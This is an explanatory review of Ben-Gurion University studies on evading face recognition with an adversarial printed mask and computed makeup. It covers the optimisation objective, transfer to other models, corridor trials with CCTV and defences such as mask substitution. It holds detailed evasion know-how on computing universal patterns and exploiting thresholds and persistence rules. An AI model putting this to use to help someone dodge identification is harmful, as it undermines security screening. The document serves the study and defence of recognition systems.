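# Yuval Elovici's research on evading face recognition with printed masks and makeup

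## How face recognition identifies people and how it can be evaded

Face recognition systems identify people by comparing a camera image of a face with stored images of known people. Airports, subways and workplaces use them to admit authorised people or look for wanted ones. In the autumn of 2021, researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, in Israel, released two studies on evading these systems, the first with makeup and the second with a printed fabric mask. Yuval Elovici co-wrote both. He heads Cyber@BGU, the university's cyber security centre, and is a professor of software and information systems engineering, according to Americans for Ben-Gurion University (2024), a US organisation that supports the university.

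In September 2021, Nitzan Guetta, Asaf Shabtai and Elovici released the makeup study, *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, with Inderjeet Singh and Satoru Momiyama of NEC, the Japanese electronics company. They designed everyday makeup for each of 20 people. When the participants wore it, a camera system recognised them in 1.22% of the frames in which it found their faces, compared with 47.57% when they wore no makeup.

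The mask study, *Adversarial Mask* (Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues, 2021), followed in November. The researchers printed a single pattern on fabric masks for 30 people to wear. A camera system identified only one of the 30 in these masks, but at least 25 in each of the comparison masks. Alon Zolfi, Elovici and Shabtai wrote the paper with Shai Avidan of Tel Aviv University. They presented it in September 2022 at ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference. The two first authors, Guetta and Zolfi, both doctoral students, explained the work in the press.

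### From video frame to identity

The kind of camera system that both studies attacked processes video frame by frame. A face detector, itself a neural network, searches each frame for faces, cuts them out and marks landmarks on them. The system uses these landmarks to align each face, turning and scaling it so that the features sit where the recognition model expects them. The models in the mask study take aligned images of only 112 by 112 pixels.

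The recognition model, a second neural network, then computes an embedding: a list of numbers, built so that images of one person give similar lists. This property comes from training. Guetta and colleagues describe one training method, which originated with a 2015 model named FaceNet. The network f receives three photographs at a time: an anchor image a of some person, another image p of the same person, and an image n of somebody else. Training adjusts the network so that, as far as possible, every such triple satisfies

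‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α ≤ ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

Two images of the same person should therefore be closer together than images of two different people, by at least the margin α. ArcFace, the main kind of model in both studies, learns from the angles between embeddings instead of the distances.

For each person it is supposed to know, the system keeps a template, which is the stored embedding of that enrolled person. In the mask study each template was an average over several photographs. The system compares a new embedding e with every template t by their cosine similarity,

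cos(e, t) = (e · t) / (‖e‖ ‖t‖)

This is a score from −1 to 1 for how closely the two embeddings point the same way. The system picks the template with the highest score as the candidate, but declares a match only if that score exceeds the verification threshold. Otherwise, it treats the person as unknown.

In the mask study, Zolfi and colleagues set their camera system's match threshold at 0.38. On photographs from a public collection, bare faces scored 0.68 on average against the right person's template. Faces with a blue disposable mask, which the researchers added digitally, scored 0.55. Both averages are above the threshold, so a typical image of either kind gives a match. They then added a mask with an adversarial pattern, meaning colours computed to mislead a recognition model. The average fell to about 0.1, which is too low for the system to recognise an enrolled person.

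The score of 0.55 is partly due to how the researchers built the templates. With templates made only from bare-faced photographs, the blue mask scored 0.40, barely enough for a match. They raised this score by adding a copy of each photograph with an ordinary mask drawn on and averaging the embeddings of both. The change lowered the score for bare faces slightly, from 0.73 to 0.68. It also made the test harder for the attacker, because the templates already allowed for a covered mouth and nose.

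### The threshold and the persistence rule

The operator chooses the threshold, which strongly affects how easy the system is to evade. A low threshold produces false matches. Engineers measure these by the false acceptance rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly declares a match. Zolfi and colleagues added masks to photographs of 1,000 people from a public collection and chose the threshold that gave a false acceptance rate of 1%, which was 0.38. Other uses call for other thresholds. *AdvHat* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019) reports thresholds for ArcFace on one benchmark that range from 0.328, for a false acceptance rate of 10%, to 0.823, for a rate of 0.1%.

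A high threshold also makes the system reject people it should recognise. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues measured this in *Accessorize to a Crime*, a 2016 study of eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, using a network they had trained to recognise 143 people. Their network gave probabilities instead of cosine similarities, but the trade-off is the same. At a threshold of 0.90, it accepted 92% of genuine matches and 0.4% of false ones. When they raised the threshold enough to remove the false matches, it accepted only 41% of the genuine ones. A strict system is therefore easier to evade, because a disguise doesn't have to lower the similarity as much.

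Even a rate of 1% produces frequent false matches on a watch list, the set of enrolled people whose appearance should raise an alert. If the list has 100 names and the 1% holds for every comparison, a passing stranger would score above the threshold for one name per frame, on average. To reduce false alarms, both studies added a persistence rule, which requires the system to recognise a person in several frames before it counts them as identified. Guetta and colleagues required seven frames, while Zolfi and colleagues required seven out of any ten consecutive frames.

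The persistence rule also helps someone trying to evade the system. Under the seven-in-ten version, a person whom the model recognises in six of every ten frames can walk past without an alert. The rule also makes the two papers' headline results not directly comparable. The makeup study's 1.22% is the share of frames with a detected face in which the system correctly recognises the person, while the mask study's one in 30 is a count of people after the rule is applied.

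### What an attacker wants and what an attacker knows

Both studies are about dodging, in which a person changes their appearance so that the system fails to recognise them. The other possible aim is impersonation, in which a person tries to be recognised as a specific someone else. The definition of dodging has changed slightly over the years. The network that Sharif and colleagues attacked in 2016 assigned every face to somebody on its list, so dodging meant being identified as a different person on that list. In a system with a threshold, it is enough to match no one. Dodging is useful mainly against a watch list, since a door that opens only for authorised staff will stay closed to a person it doesn't recognise. Face detection still works when someone dodges recognition. The system finds a face in the frame but fails to connect it with the person's name.

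Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's inner workings and calculate how each change of colour will affect the similarity score. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the inner workings. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, consider the white-box assumption often impractical outside the laboratory. Their black-box attacker can still submit images to the model and see the results. Guetta and colleagues assume a more limited attacker, who has no access to the target system and can only alter their own face before walking into view.

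Such an attacker needs a surrogate model, which the attacker has and uses in place of the one under attack. In the makeup study, FaceNet was the surrogate and ArcFace the target. The attack relies on transfer, meaning that a pattern computed on one model also fools a different one. Transfer does occur, but its success rate varies. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues took video frames in which their newer eyeglasses had fooled one type of network and ran them through another. Between 44% and 52% of the frames that had fooled a VGG-type network also fooled an OpenFace-type network, compared with 20% to 28% in the opposite direction.

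The mask study uses a universal pattern, a single adversarial pattern meant to work for any wearer. The makeup study instead computed a new pattern for each person, which takes time and expertise. Wang and colleagues note that universal patterns are harder to compute and tend to succeed less often. "Universal" refers only to wearers, because the pattern still depends on the recognition model it was computed against, as Zolfi explained in Help Net Security's *Researchers defeat facial recognition systems with universal face mask*.

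Zolfi and colleagues describe their attack as the first physical universal attack on face recognition. Sharif and colleagues had already tested a universal attack digitally in their 2018 paper. They computed eyeglass patterns from photographs of 100 people and added them to photographs of others. With a set of ten such patterns, 92% to 94% of those other people could dodge recognition. They did not print that set and try it on people.

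### Glasses, hats and the problem of being noticed

Researchers had been putting adversarial patterns on wearable items since 2016, when Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames on glossy paper for about 22 US cents a pair. Three of them were photographed wearing the frames. With white-box access, dodging worked in 80% to 100% of the images, and impersonation of randomly chosen people worked in 16% to 100%. In 2019 Komkov and Petiushko stuck a colour-printed paper rectangle on a hat. Again with white-box access, they computed a separate sticker for each of ten people. For nine of them, the similarity to the wearer's own template was 0.2 or lower. The stickers also weakened recognition by other models, though by less. In *Adv-Makeup* (2021), Yin, Wang and colleagues moved the pattern onto the skin, as a patch of eye shadow applied like a temporary tattoo. They aimed at impersonation,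 which they regard as much harder than dodging, and tested the patches on 20 people against two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's.

Guetta and colleagues raise two objections to evading face recognition with printed patterns. Printed glasses, stickers and patches look odd, and in an airport a human supervisor may be watching the same cameras. People also often have to take off glasses and hats for an identity check, which removes the pattern.

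Evidence supports the first objection, at least for the eyeglasses. Sharif and colleagues had picked glasses because people wear them anyway, and a wearer could plausibly deny any trick. But one of the three wearers could dodge one of the networks only in larger frames, which the researchers admitted were less discreet. They also said that inconspicuousness is subjective and that only studies with human subjects could measure it properly. When they ran such a study for their 2018 paper, participants could tell patterns of the 2016 kind from real eyeglass designs, while the newer patterns looked more natural.

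Makeup seemed to answer both objections, because travellers aren't asked to remove it at checkpoints and ordinary cosmetics in ordinary colours attract little notice. Guetta told Communications of the ACM that the group chose makeup as a "potential and unnoticeable means" of evasion that researchers had hardly explored in the physical world. In contrast, CV Dazzle, a 2010 project by the artist Adam Harvey, used bold makeup and hairstyles to stop software from finding a face at all. John Magee, a computer scientist at Clark University, said in the same article that this style draws attention to its wearers. Guetta also conceded there that natural-looking adversarial makeup is not trivial to produce. Because such makeup is subtle, other people can still recognise the wearer, as The Times of Israel pointed out, so it offers no protection from a guard who is holding a photograph.

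The case for the mask depended on the pandemic. By 2021 covered faces were normal in public places and recognition models coped reasonably well with ordinary masks, so a mask alone was unlikely to alert a guard or set off an alarm. This argument is weaker wherever masks have become rare. Zolfi and colleagues also point out that their pattern continues the contour of the face, but the pattern resembles the lower half of a human face, and a mask with a mouth and chin on it looks stranger than a plain blue one. The objection about checkpoints applies to a mask as much as to a hat, which may be why the study is set in a corridor where nobody has to stop for the camera.

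Each team described earlier disguises as conspicuous. Yin and colleagues called the glasses and the hat sticker noticeable and their own eye shadow imperceptible. A few months later, Guetta and colleagues said the main limitation of that eye-shadow patch was how conspicuous it was. Zolfi and colleagues, a team that again included Elovici and Shabtai, then listed the group's own makeup study among the attacks too conspicuous to let a person blend in. Guetta and colleagues measured how colourful their makeup was, and Zolfi and colleagues could point to how common masks were in 2021, but neither team showed its disguise to onlookers and asked whether they noticed anything unusual.

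## How the mask pattern and the makeup were designed and tested on images

Both teams designed their disguises on photographs before anyone wore them. Zolfi and colleagues used an optimisation program to set the colour of every pixel on the mask. Guetta and colleagues had a person add makeup to a photograph in an app, following a computed map of the facial regions that most affected a recognition model's output.

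### Drawing the mask on a photograph

To compute a pattern that works for any wearer, Zolfi and colleagues needed pictures of many people wearing it. They wrote software that draws the current version of the pattern onto an existing photograph of a face, because the pattern changes at every step of the computation and they could not print and photograph each version.

A real mask curves around the cheeks and rises over the nose, and part of it disappears from view when the head turns. A flat rectangle pasted over the mouth would imitate this poorly, so the software has to estimate the 3D shape of the face from a single photograph. Feng, Wu and colleagues had published a suitable method in *Joint 3D Face Reconstruction and Dense Alignment with Position Map Regression Network* (2018).

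Their method uses a UV position map, a square image in which each pixel represents a fixed point on the face, so the tip of the nose is always in the same place. Each pixel stores the point's x, y and z coordinates in space instead of a color. A neural network computes the map from the photograph in about 10 milliseconds and also estimates the parts of the face that the camera could not see. The map is 256 by 256 pixels and describes a face with more than 45,000 points.

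The mask software first finds the landmarks of the face, which show where the mask belongs. It then uses the 3D shape to flatten both the face and the mask into the square layout. There it shifts, turns and recolours the mask slightly and lays it over the face. Finally, it converts the result back into an ordinary photograph, in which the mask follows the curves of the face. A mask keeps its shape fairly well when worn, so the team did not model wrinkles separately, unlike researchers working on T-shirt patterns.

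Each of these steps also had to be differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how much a small change in any mask pixel would change the final similarity score. The mask has 60 by 112 pixels with three colour values each, or 20,160 numbers. The gradient lists these rates of change and shows which way to adjust each number to lower the score. Without it, the team would have had to change the numbers one at a time to learn the effect of each.

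The calculation runs backwards from the score to the embedding, then to the photograph, then to the mask, multiplying the rates of change at each step. It fails if any step has no usable rate. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) explain in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* why drawing a pattern on a 3D shape can have usable rates. Once the object's position is fixed, each pixel of the finished image is a weighted sum of pattern pixels plus a constant, and the weights are the rates of change. For example, if a pixel on the cheek takes 70% of its colour from one mask pixel and 30% from the next, brightening the first by 0.1 brightens the cheek pixel by 0.07.

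The small random shifts and colour changes are included because an adversarial pattern computed for one exact view often stops working when the view changes slightly. Athalye and colleagues addressed this by optimising the average result over many randomly chosen conditions. They used this method to colour a 3D-printed turtle, which an image classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints and a turtle in only two. They also found that a pattern generally needs stronger changes to work under a wider range of conditions.

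Zolfi and colleagues used random shifts and rotations to imitate a mask that sits crookedly, and random changes in contrast, brightness and noise to imitate different lighting and camera imperfections.

### The objective

In each round, the program takes a random batch of photographs of different people, draws the current mask on them and computes the embeddings. It compares each embedding with the template of the person in the photograph, then adjusts the mask to lower the average similarity. In symbols, it looks for the mask M that minimises

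E[ (cos(f(R(M, x)), t) + 1) / 2 ] + λ · TV(M)

Here x is a photograph, R(M, x) is the same photograph with the mask M drawn on it under random conditions, f is the recognition model, t is the person's template, and E is the average over photographs and conditions. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 changes the range of the cosine similarity from −1 to 1 to 0 to 1.

The second term, the total variation, is a penalty for abrupt colour changes. It compares each pixel p with two of its neighbours:

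TV(M) = Σ √( (p(i,k) − p(i+1,k))² + (p(i,k) − p(i,k+1))² )

Without a penalty on total variation, the program could produce a fine speckle that a fabric printer and a distant camera would blur. The penalty can add at most 0.1 to the objective, because the team set its weight λ at 0.1 and gives the range of the total variation as 0 to 1. By comparison, lowering the average similarity from 0.7 to 0.1 reduces the first term by 0.3.

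Operators choose different verification thresholds, so the team left the threshold out of the objective and tried to push the similarity as low as possible. For some masks, they also averaged the objective's first term over several recognition models, hoping for a pattern that would work on all of them.

The training set was a small one of 500 photographs, five each of 50 men and 50 women, from the public collection CASIA-WebFace. The mask started out white.

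### Results for the mask

Zolfi and colleagues tested the finished pattern on about 20,000 photographs of 200 other people from the same collection. This was a white-box test because it used the same 100-layer ArcFace model they had used to compute the pattern. The average similarity was about 0.1, compared with about 0.7 without a mask. In a related experiment with about 10,000 photographs of 100 people, the model recognised only 0.4% of the faces wearing the pattern.

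The researchers also computed a separate mask for each person to see how much better it would work than the single pattern for everyone. The personal masks lowered the similarity by only about another 0.1, so an attacker would gain little from using one against this model. However, a defender who had learned to spot the universal pattern might miss a personal mask.

The team compared the pattern with ordinary, random and face-patterned control masks. The face-patterned masks are the most informative because the adversarial pattern itself resembles the lower half of a face, so they test whether any picture of another person's mouth and chin would confuse the model. Masks showing the lower half of a woman's or a man's face reduced the similarity only to about 0.45, still above the team's threshold of 0.38, so most of the effect comes from the optimisation.

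All these figures depend on how the team built the templates. It computed the adversarial pattern against templates made only from bare-faced photographs, but the pattern still worked when tested against templates that also included masked copies. Adding the copies raised the average similarity for a black mask from 0.407 to 0.549 and for a white mask from 0.428 to 0.561, in addition to the gain for blue masks described earlier. The copies showed the same three kinds of mask, so these gains are for masks that the operator has anticipated. An operator who enrolled people with blue masks might gain less when they turned up in patterned ones.

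### Transfer to other models and other people

To measure transfer, the team also tested patterns on models and people not used to compute them. Lower figures mean a more successful attack.

| Pattern computed on | Tested on | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, 100 layers | ArcFace, 50 layers | 0.168 |
| ArcFace, 100 layers | ArcFace, 34 layers | 0.182 |
| ArcFace, 100 layers | ArcFace, 18 layers | 0.282 |
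| MagFace, 100 layers | MagFace, 100 layers (same model) | 0.065 |
| MagFace, 100 layers | CosFace, 100 layers | 0.2 |
| MagFace, 100 layers | ArcFace, 100 layers | 0.255 |
| CASIA-WebFace photographs | CelebA photographs | 0.128 |
| CASIA-WebFace photographs | MS-Celeb photographs | 0.114 |
| Photographs of men | Photographs of women | 0.097 |
| Photographs of women | Photographs of men | 0.145 |

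A pattern computed on 100 people from one collection worked nearly as well on new people from two other collections, and a pattern computed on one sex also worked on the other. This is good evidence that the pattern is universal in the sense that it works for any wearer.

Changing the model mattered more. The pattern from the 100-layer model became weaker on shallower networks, and the MagFace pattern gave results three to four times as far from zero on the other two models as on MagFace itself. Zolfi and colleagues suggested that this may be because the MagFace pattern's colours were quite different from the others'. Computing one pattern on all the models together gave better results across the whole set, though not better than a pattern computed for and tested on a single model.

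All the figures in the table are below the match threshold of 0.38. But the team calculated that threshold for the 100-layer ArcFace model, and other models may need different ones. A score of 0.282 on the 18-layer network could be closer to a match than it looks.

The models were all ResNets, a standard network design that comes in various depths. They differed in depth and in loss function, the formula that measures a network's error during training. *ArcFace* (Deng, 2018) presents one such function, and CosFace and MagFace are others. The team used four depths with ArcFace, the same four with CosFace, and one with MagFace, for a total of nine models. Their results therefore show transfer among ResNets but don't establish what would happen with a different kind of network. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) reports that vision transformers, a newer design, resist such patterns considerably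 better than convolutional networks like ResNet, although some transfer occurred on every model tested.

Zolfi and colleagues also note that all their patterns look like a man's face, including the one they computed from photographs of women only. They suggest that this might reveal a hidden bias in the recognition models, but they judged the resemblance by eye and ran no experiment to find its cause. The control masks don't support this idea either, since a real man's face printed on a mask lowered the similarity about as much as a woman's.

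### Choosing where the makeup goes

Guetta and colleagues needed a design that a makeup artist could apply and other people would find normal, so they could not let a program choose every pixel. They worked on one frontal photograph of each participant. A program computed a heatmap showing how strongly each region of the face affects recognition, and someone added makeup to the most important region in the photograph. The researchers then ran the new image through FaceNet, their surrogate model. If FaceNet still recognised the person, they repeated the process on the edited image. They stopped as soon as recognition failed, since more makeup would have looked less natural.

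Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained their network with the three-image formula described earlier. For the heatmap, Guetta and colleagues reversed it by swapping the two distances:

L = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + 0.8)

The anchor a is the photograph that receives the makeup, p is another photograph of the participant, and n is a photograph of a randomly chosen person who is not on the watch list. L falls as a moves away from p and towards n.

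FaceNet's squared distances run from 0 for identical embeddings to 4 for opposite ones. If, before any makeup, the anchor is at a distance of 0.5 from the participant's other photograph and 1.7 from the stranger's, then L = 1.7 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.0. If makeup changes these distances to 1.2 and 1.4, L drops to 1.4 − 1.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. L would reach zero only if the anchor were 0.8 closer to the stranger's photograph than to the participant's.

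The program calculates how much a slight change to each pixel of the photograph would change L. The heatmap highlights the pixels with the largest effect, which tend to be in areas such as the nose and cheeks.

Software generated only the heatmap, although Motherboard's *Researchers Defeated Advanced Facial Recognition Tech Using Makeup* refers to "software-generated makeup patterns". A person chose the colours, shapes and amount of makeup and applied it with YouCam Makeup, a selfie app. The team restricted this person to conventional techniques: eyeshadow, eyelashes, blush, lipstick, contouring in light and dark brown, and changes to the shape of the eyebrows. It did not allow flowers, beauty marks or colours such as blue or green. The heatmap shows how important a region is but not whether to darken or lighten it, so the team had to test the makeup on FaceNet after each round.

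The team describes this test inconsistently. The loop continues while the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) is below 0.368, so it ends when the similarity is 0.632 or less. Guetta and colleagues call 0.368 the surrogate model's threshold, but in the same sentence they identify that model as ArcFace, which was their target and for which they give a threshold of 0.42 elsewhere. If the loop had run on ArcFace, the attack would not have been black-box. It is more likely that they wrote the wrong name, because they prepared the images for the surrogate at 160 by 160 pixels, whereas their ArcFace model takes images of 112 by 112, and they name FaceNet as the surrogate everywhere else.

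### Results for the makeup

With the finished digital makeup, all 20 participants evaded both FaceNet and ArcFace. Success on FaceNet was guaranteed because the team kept adding makeup until it succeeded. The ArcFace result is more informative because that model had no role in the design. It may also be a harder test of transfer than any in the mask study. Schroff and colleagues built FaceNet on two network designs that both predate ResNet, so the makeup probably had to work across design families, though Guetta and colleagues don't specify which version of FaceNet they used.

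The sample is small, with one photograph per person, all taken from the front. Even if the makeup worked for only 90% of people, a test on 20 people would show no failures about one time in eight.

For comparison, the team gave each participant random makeup in a second image. Both models still recognised everyone. The random makeup was slightly stronger than the adversarial makeup, so the amount of makeup doesn't explain the result. Average intensity was 2.85 for the random makeup and 2.64 for the adversarial makeup, on a scale that measures how colourful the difference is between the images with and without makeup.

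It is less clear how much the heatmap contributed. The team tested the adversarial makeup repeatedly on FaceNet but apparently did not do the same for the random makeup. Someone who applied makeup in arbitrary places and kept testing it might also have succeeded eventually. To find out, the team would have needed a third condition with the same repeated testing but no heatmap.

### Two different kinds of design

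The mask program adjusts 20,160 numbers at once, using the gradient to choose the direction of each change, while the makeup designer has a few cosmetics and a heatmap showing where to apply them. The mask is therefore much easier to reproduce. Zolfi and colleagues put their code online, and anyone with a suitable recognition model can run it and print the result for any number of wearers. The makeup requires a new session for every face, and two designers with the same heatmap could produce different looks. Communications of the ACM reports Guetta's view that suitable makeup is easier to produce for men.

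To prepare for real cameras, the mask team trained its program on images with crooked masks, poor lighting and noise, but the makeup team used a single clean photograph per person with no random variation. In *Face De-Identification*, a survey of ways to hide identity in images, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) report that patterns lose much of their effect in realistic conditions if their designers have not modelled the effects of lenses, sensors and image compression. This suggests that the makeup was more likely to fail in front of a camera, although broad areas of brown shading may survive blurring better than a detailed print.

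## Trials with people walking past cameras

Both disguises worked when people wore them past real cameras, although the mask lost more than half of the advantage it had shown on photographs. In both studies, enrolled participants walked along a corridor, and a face detector called MTCNN passed their faces to an ArcFace recognition model. The trials differed mainly in what the attacker knew about the model. The mask trial was white-box, because Zolfi and colleagues attacked the same model they had used to compute their pattern, while the makeup trial by Guetta and colleagues was black-box.

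### The mask trial

The mask trial had 30 participants, 15 women and 15 men. A single network camera recorded a long corridor, and each participant walked along it seven times: once with a bare face, once in each of four control masks, and once in each of two adversarial masks. One adversarial mask was white fabric with the pattern printed on it, and the other was paper cut to the same shape. Each participant's template was made from two photographs and a copy of each photograph with an ordinary mask drawn on.

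The match threshold was 0.38, and the persistence rule required seven recognised frames in any ten.

| Worn on the face | Recognition rate | Average similarity | Participants identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.83% | 0.52 | 30 of 30 |
| Blue disposable mask | 53.04% | 0.401 | 30 of 30 |
| Mask with random colours | 54.76% | 0.412 | 30 of 30 |
| Mask with a woman's lower face | 30.85% | 0.308 | 29 of 30 |
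| Mask with a man's lower face | 28.36% | 0.311 | 25 of 30 |
| Adversarial mask, fabric | 5.72% | 0.226 | 1 of 30 |
| Adversarial mask, paper | 4.61% | 0.181 | 0 of 30 |

Zolfi and colleagues give the last column in percentages. Their 3.34% for the fabric mask means the system identified one wearer in 30.

The same 30 people wore every mask, so differences between people cannot explain these results. The random mask had no more effect than the blue one, which shows that a busy print is not enough to disrupt recognition. Masks printed with somebody else's mouth and chin did have an effect. In the corridor, they produced about half of the drop in similarity between a blue mask and the adversarial one, compared with less than a quarter on photographs. Even so, the system identified at least 25 of the 30 people in each of these masks.

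The gap between the adversarial mask and an ordinary one was also smaller in the corridor. On photographs, the adversarial pattern scored about 0.45 lower than a blue mask, but the printed fabric version scored only 0.175 lower. Ordinary faces scored lower in the corridor, probably because people were moving and some distance from the lens, and the blue mask scored only 0.02 above the threshold. The adversarial pattern's score rose from about 0.1 to 0.226, partly because the printer could not reproduce the original colours accurately on fabric. The paper version worked slightly better.

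An operator would have to lower the threshold to about 0.23 to recognise someone wearing the fabric mask in a typical frame. On the benchmark that Komkov and Petiushko used, even a threshold of 0.328 gave a false acceptance rate of 10%. At that rate, checking a stranger against 100 names would produce about ten false matches per frame.

The live result applies only to an attacker who has the recognition model. Zolfi and colleagues later ran other models on the recorded frames. This is a reasonable way to test transfer, because the wearers would have walked the same way whichever model was used. However, it did not test the attack with a new camera, corridor or lighting.

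### Why a low recognition rate may not be enough

The system identified 25 of the 30 people who wore the mask with a man's face, even though the recognition rate was only 28%. The persistence rule explains how this can happen.

Suppose that the system had a 28% chance of recognising the wearer in each frame, independently of all the other frames. The probability of at least seven recognised frames in a given window of ten would then be

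P = Σ C(10, k) · 0.28ᵏ · 0.72¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 7 to 10

which is about 0.7%. A walk contains many overlapping windows, so the chance of an identification somewhere along the way is higher. But in a walk of 100 frames it would still be below 30%, while the trial's figure was 83%.

The recognised frames must therefore have come in clusters. This is normal for video, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and a face is easier to recognise when it is close to the camera and turned towards it. Some wearers probably also had recognition rates well above the average.

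To evade such a system, a person has to stay unrecognisable even in the second or so when the system matches their face most closely, so a low average similarity is weak evidence that a mask works. Both face-patterned masks had an average similarity of about 0.31, well below the threshold of 0.38, but failed to hide most of their wearers. The low averages on photographs were therefore weaker evidence for the adversarial mask than they seemed. The number of people a mask hides is the better measure, and the fabric mask hid 29 of 30.

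### The makeup trial

Guetta and colleagues recruited 20 people aged 20 to 28 and put all of them on the system's watch list. Two cameras covered a hallway from different angles and in different lighting. The participants walked past the cameras without makeup, with random makeup and with the adversarial makeup.

A makeup artist copied the design from each edited photograph onto the participant's face with ordinary cosmetics. Guetta told Motherboard that the result was "not a perfect copy" of the digital version. The makeup still worked, even though the team had not modelled lighting or camera effects when designing it.

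The average recognition rates conceal large differences between people:

| Condition | Average | Lowest participant | Highest participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No makeup | 47.57% | 20.69% | 73.68% |
| Random makeup | 33.73% | 4.39% | 65.0% |
| Adversarial makeup | 1.22% | 0% | 5.22% |

When the 20 participants wore adversarial makeup, the system never recognised 12 of them, and neither camera raised an alert for anyone. The results for random makeup were much less consistent. It made three participants easier to recognise than they had been without makeup, but for participant 9 it was enough to lower the recognition rate to 4.39% and prevent an alert. Some of this variation may come from the walks themselves, since a person who looks up at the camera on one walk and down on the next will get different rates.

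The lack of alerts also depends on how long people were in view. If the seven recognised frames needed for an alert can fall anywhere in a walk, a person with a recognition rate of 5.22% would trigger one after about 134 frames, or less than 15 seconds at ten frames a second. Someone queuing in front of a camera could easily be in view for longer, although a participant with the average rate of 1.22% would need about 570 frames.

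The makeup reduced the recognition rate to about a fortieth of its value for bare faces, while the fabric mask reduced it to about a thirteenth, even though the makeup was painted by hand for use against an unknown model and the mask's pattern was computed on the model it attacked. One possible reason is that each makeup design was for a single person. Another is that the system in the makeup trial was worse at recognising people to begin with. It used a higher threshold, 0.42, and failed to recognise bare faces in more than half of the frames. A typical frame was therefore already slightly below the threshold, and a modest drop in similarity could remove most of the frames that were above it. The two trials can't show which disguise is stronger, because they used different thresholds, cameras and participants.

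Zolfi and colleagues write that previous studies had not addressed attacks on a CCTV system, but the group's own makeup trial, released two months earlier, had come very close.

### How much the trials establish

The comparison conditions are the best part of both trials because they test whether anything covering the face would have had the same effect. The control masks covered the same area as the adversarial mask, and the random makeup was, in its digital version, slightly more intense than the adversarial makeup. Both left people far easier to recognise than the adversarial versions did. Compared with bare faces, the random makeup lowered the recognition rate by about 30% as much as the adversarial makeup, and the face-patterned masks lowered it by about two thirds as much as the adversarial fabric mask. Covering the face with a stranger's features therefore accounts for much of the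 adversarial mask's effect. It doesn't explain why 29 of 30 wearers went unidentified, because the system still identified at least 25 people in every control mask.

The samples are too small to show precisely how often the disguises fail. The system identified one of 30 people in the fabric mask and none of 20 in the adversarial makeup. Either result is compatible with a true identification rate of up to about 17%. At that rate, roughly one trial in 40 would still turn out as well as these did. For someone on a watch list, a risk of one in six is much worse than a risk of one in 30. But chance cannot explain the difference between one identified wearer and 25, so there is little doubt that the mask worked in this corridor.

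A more recent trial, in *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), was smaller still, with five volunteers.

It is unclear how far the results carry over to other places, because each team tested its disguise in one corridor with one detector and one live recognition model. The makeup participants were all in their twenties, so the makeup was not tested on older skin. The system in the makeup study also recognised people in only 47.57% of frames at baseline. With better cameras or more enrolment photographs, it might have kept more of its matches when people wore the makeup. The mask trial is more convincing in this respect, because its system recognised bare faces in about three quarters of frames and identified all 30 people in an ordinary mask.

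Both trials also left out guards and any identification tools besides the cameras. Erik Learned-Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who produced a widely known test set for face recognition, told Communications of the ACM that makeup makes one tool less effective without stopping the identification process. A surveillance system might also use phone or credit card data. Hair colour alone may be enough to tell one person from three others, he said, though not to pick someone out of a group of 50.

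### Replacing the mask with a blue one

Zolfi and colleagues also tested a defence they call mask substitution. Before the recognition model processes a masked face, the system digitally draws a standard blue mask over the person's own mask. The team's software for adding the adversarial pattern to photographs can also draw this blue mask. If the drawn mask covers the whole pattern, none of the pattern reaches the model. The drawn mask also hides the mouth and chin, but an ordinary mask would hide those too.

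The team tried this substitution on the photographs of faces wearing the adversarial mask, and the share the model recognised rose from 0.4% to 65.5%. They then applied it to the corridor footage of people wearing the mask, and the recognition rate rose from 5.72% to 57.3%.

That is close to the 53.04% rate for a real blue mask in the same corridor, so the substitution removed nearly all of the pattern's benefit to the wearer. The system identified all 30 participants when they wore the real blue mask, so it would probably have identified most of them after the substitution too.

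The defence is attractive because the operator doesn't need to retrain the recognition model or know what the adversarial pattern looks like. But it has to find the mask and cover it fully in every frame and at every head angle. It also wouldn't work against the makeup, because a person using that method isn't wearing a mask.

Zolfi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the substitution. Such an attacker could try to design a pattern that misplaces the landmarks, so that the blue mask is drawn in the wrong position and leaves part of the print visible. A hat or a pair of glasses could also carry a pattern outside the area that the blue mask covers. These attacks may or may not be practical, but testing the defence against only one pattern, computed without the defence in mind, was an easy test. *RADAP* (2023) tested a different defence against adversarial patches under harder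 conditions, including patch shapes that were new to the defence and three attack methods stronger than the basic one.

The group's other proposal was adversarial training, in which engineers add faces with adversarial masks to the recognition model's training images so that it learns to identify people despite the pattern. Zolfi and colleagues suggested using both universal and personal masks, but they did not train such a model. John Magee, the Clark University computer scientist who commented on the makeup study, expects the approach to work to some extent. He told Communications of the ACM that as soon as someone announces makeup that breaks a system, its developers can train it to recognise those examples.

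An attacker who obtained the retrained model could run the mask program on it and print a new pattern. Whether that pattern would work as well as the first depends on how general the model's new resistance is, which only an experiment with a retrained model could measure.

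## Later tests by other researchers and what they mean for deployed systems

Three later studies tested related disguises on systems that the Ben-Gurion researchers had not tried, including a commercial camera and several vision transformers. Most of the effects were weaker than in the two corridors, and they depended heavily on which system was attacked.

### A commercial camera

In *From Pixels to Reality*, released in March 2026, a team at Lomonosov Moscow State University attacked an off-the-shelf face recognition camera without access to its inner workings. They computed patterns with several methods, including the one from the mask study, and showed each pattern on a smartphone that a volunteer held near the mouth. Each of the five volunteers tried five personal patterns per method, five times each, for 125 trials per method.

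The mask study's method stopped the camera from recognising the volunteer in 28% of trials. The team's own method succeeded in 56%, and two older methods in 24% each.

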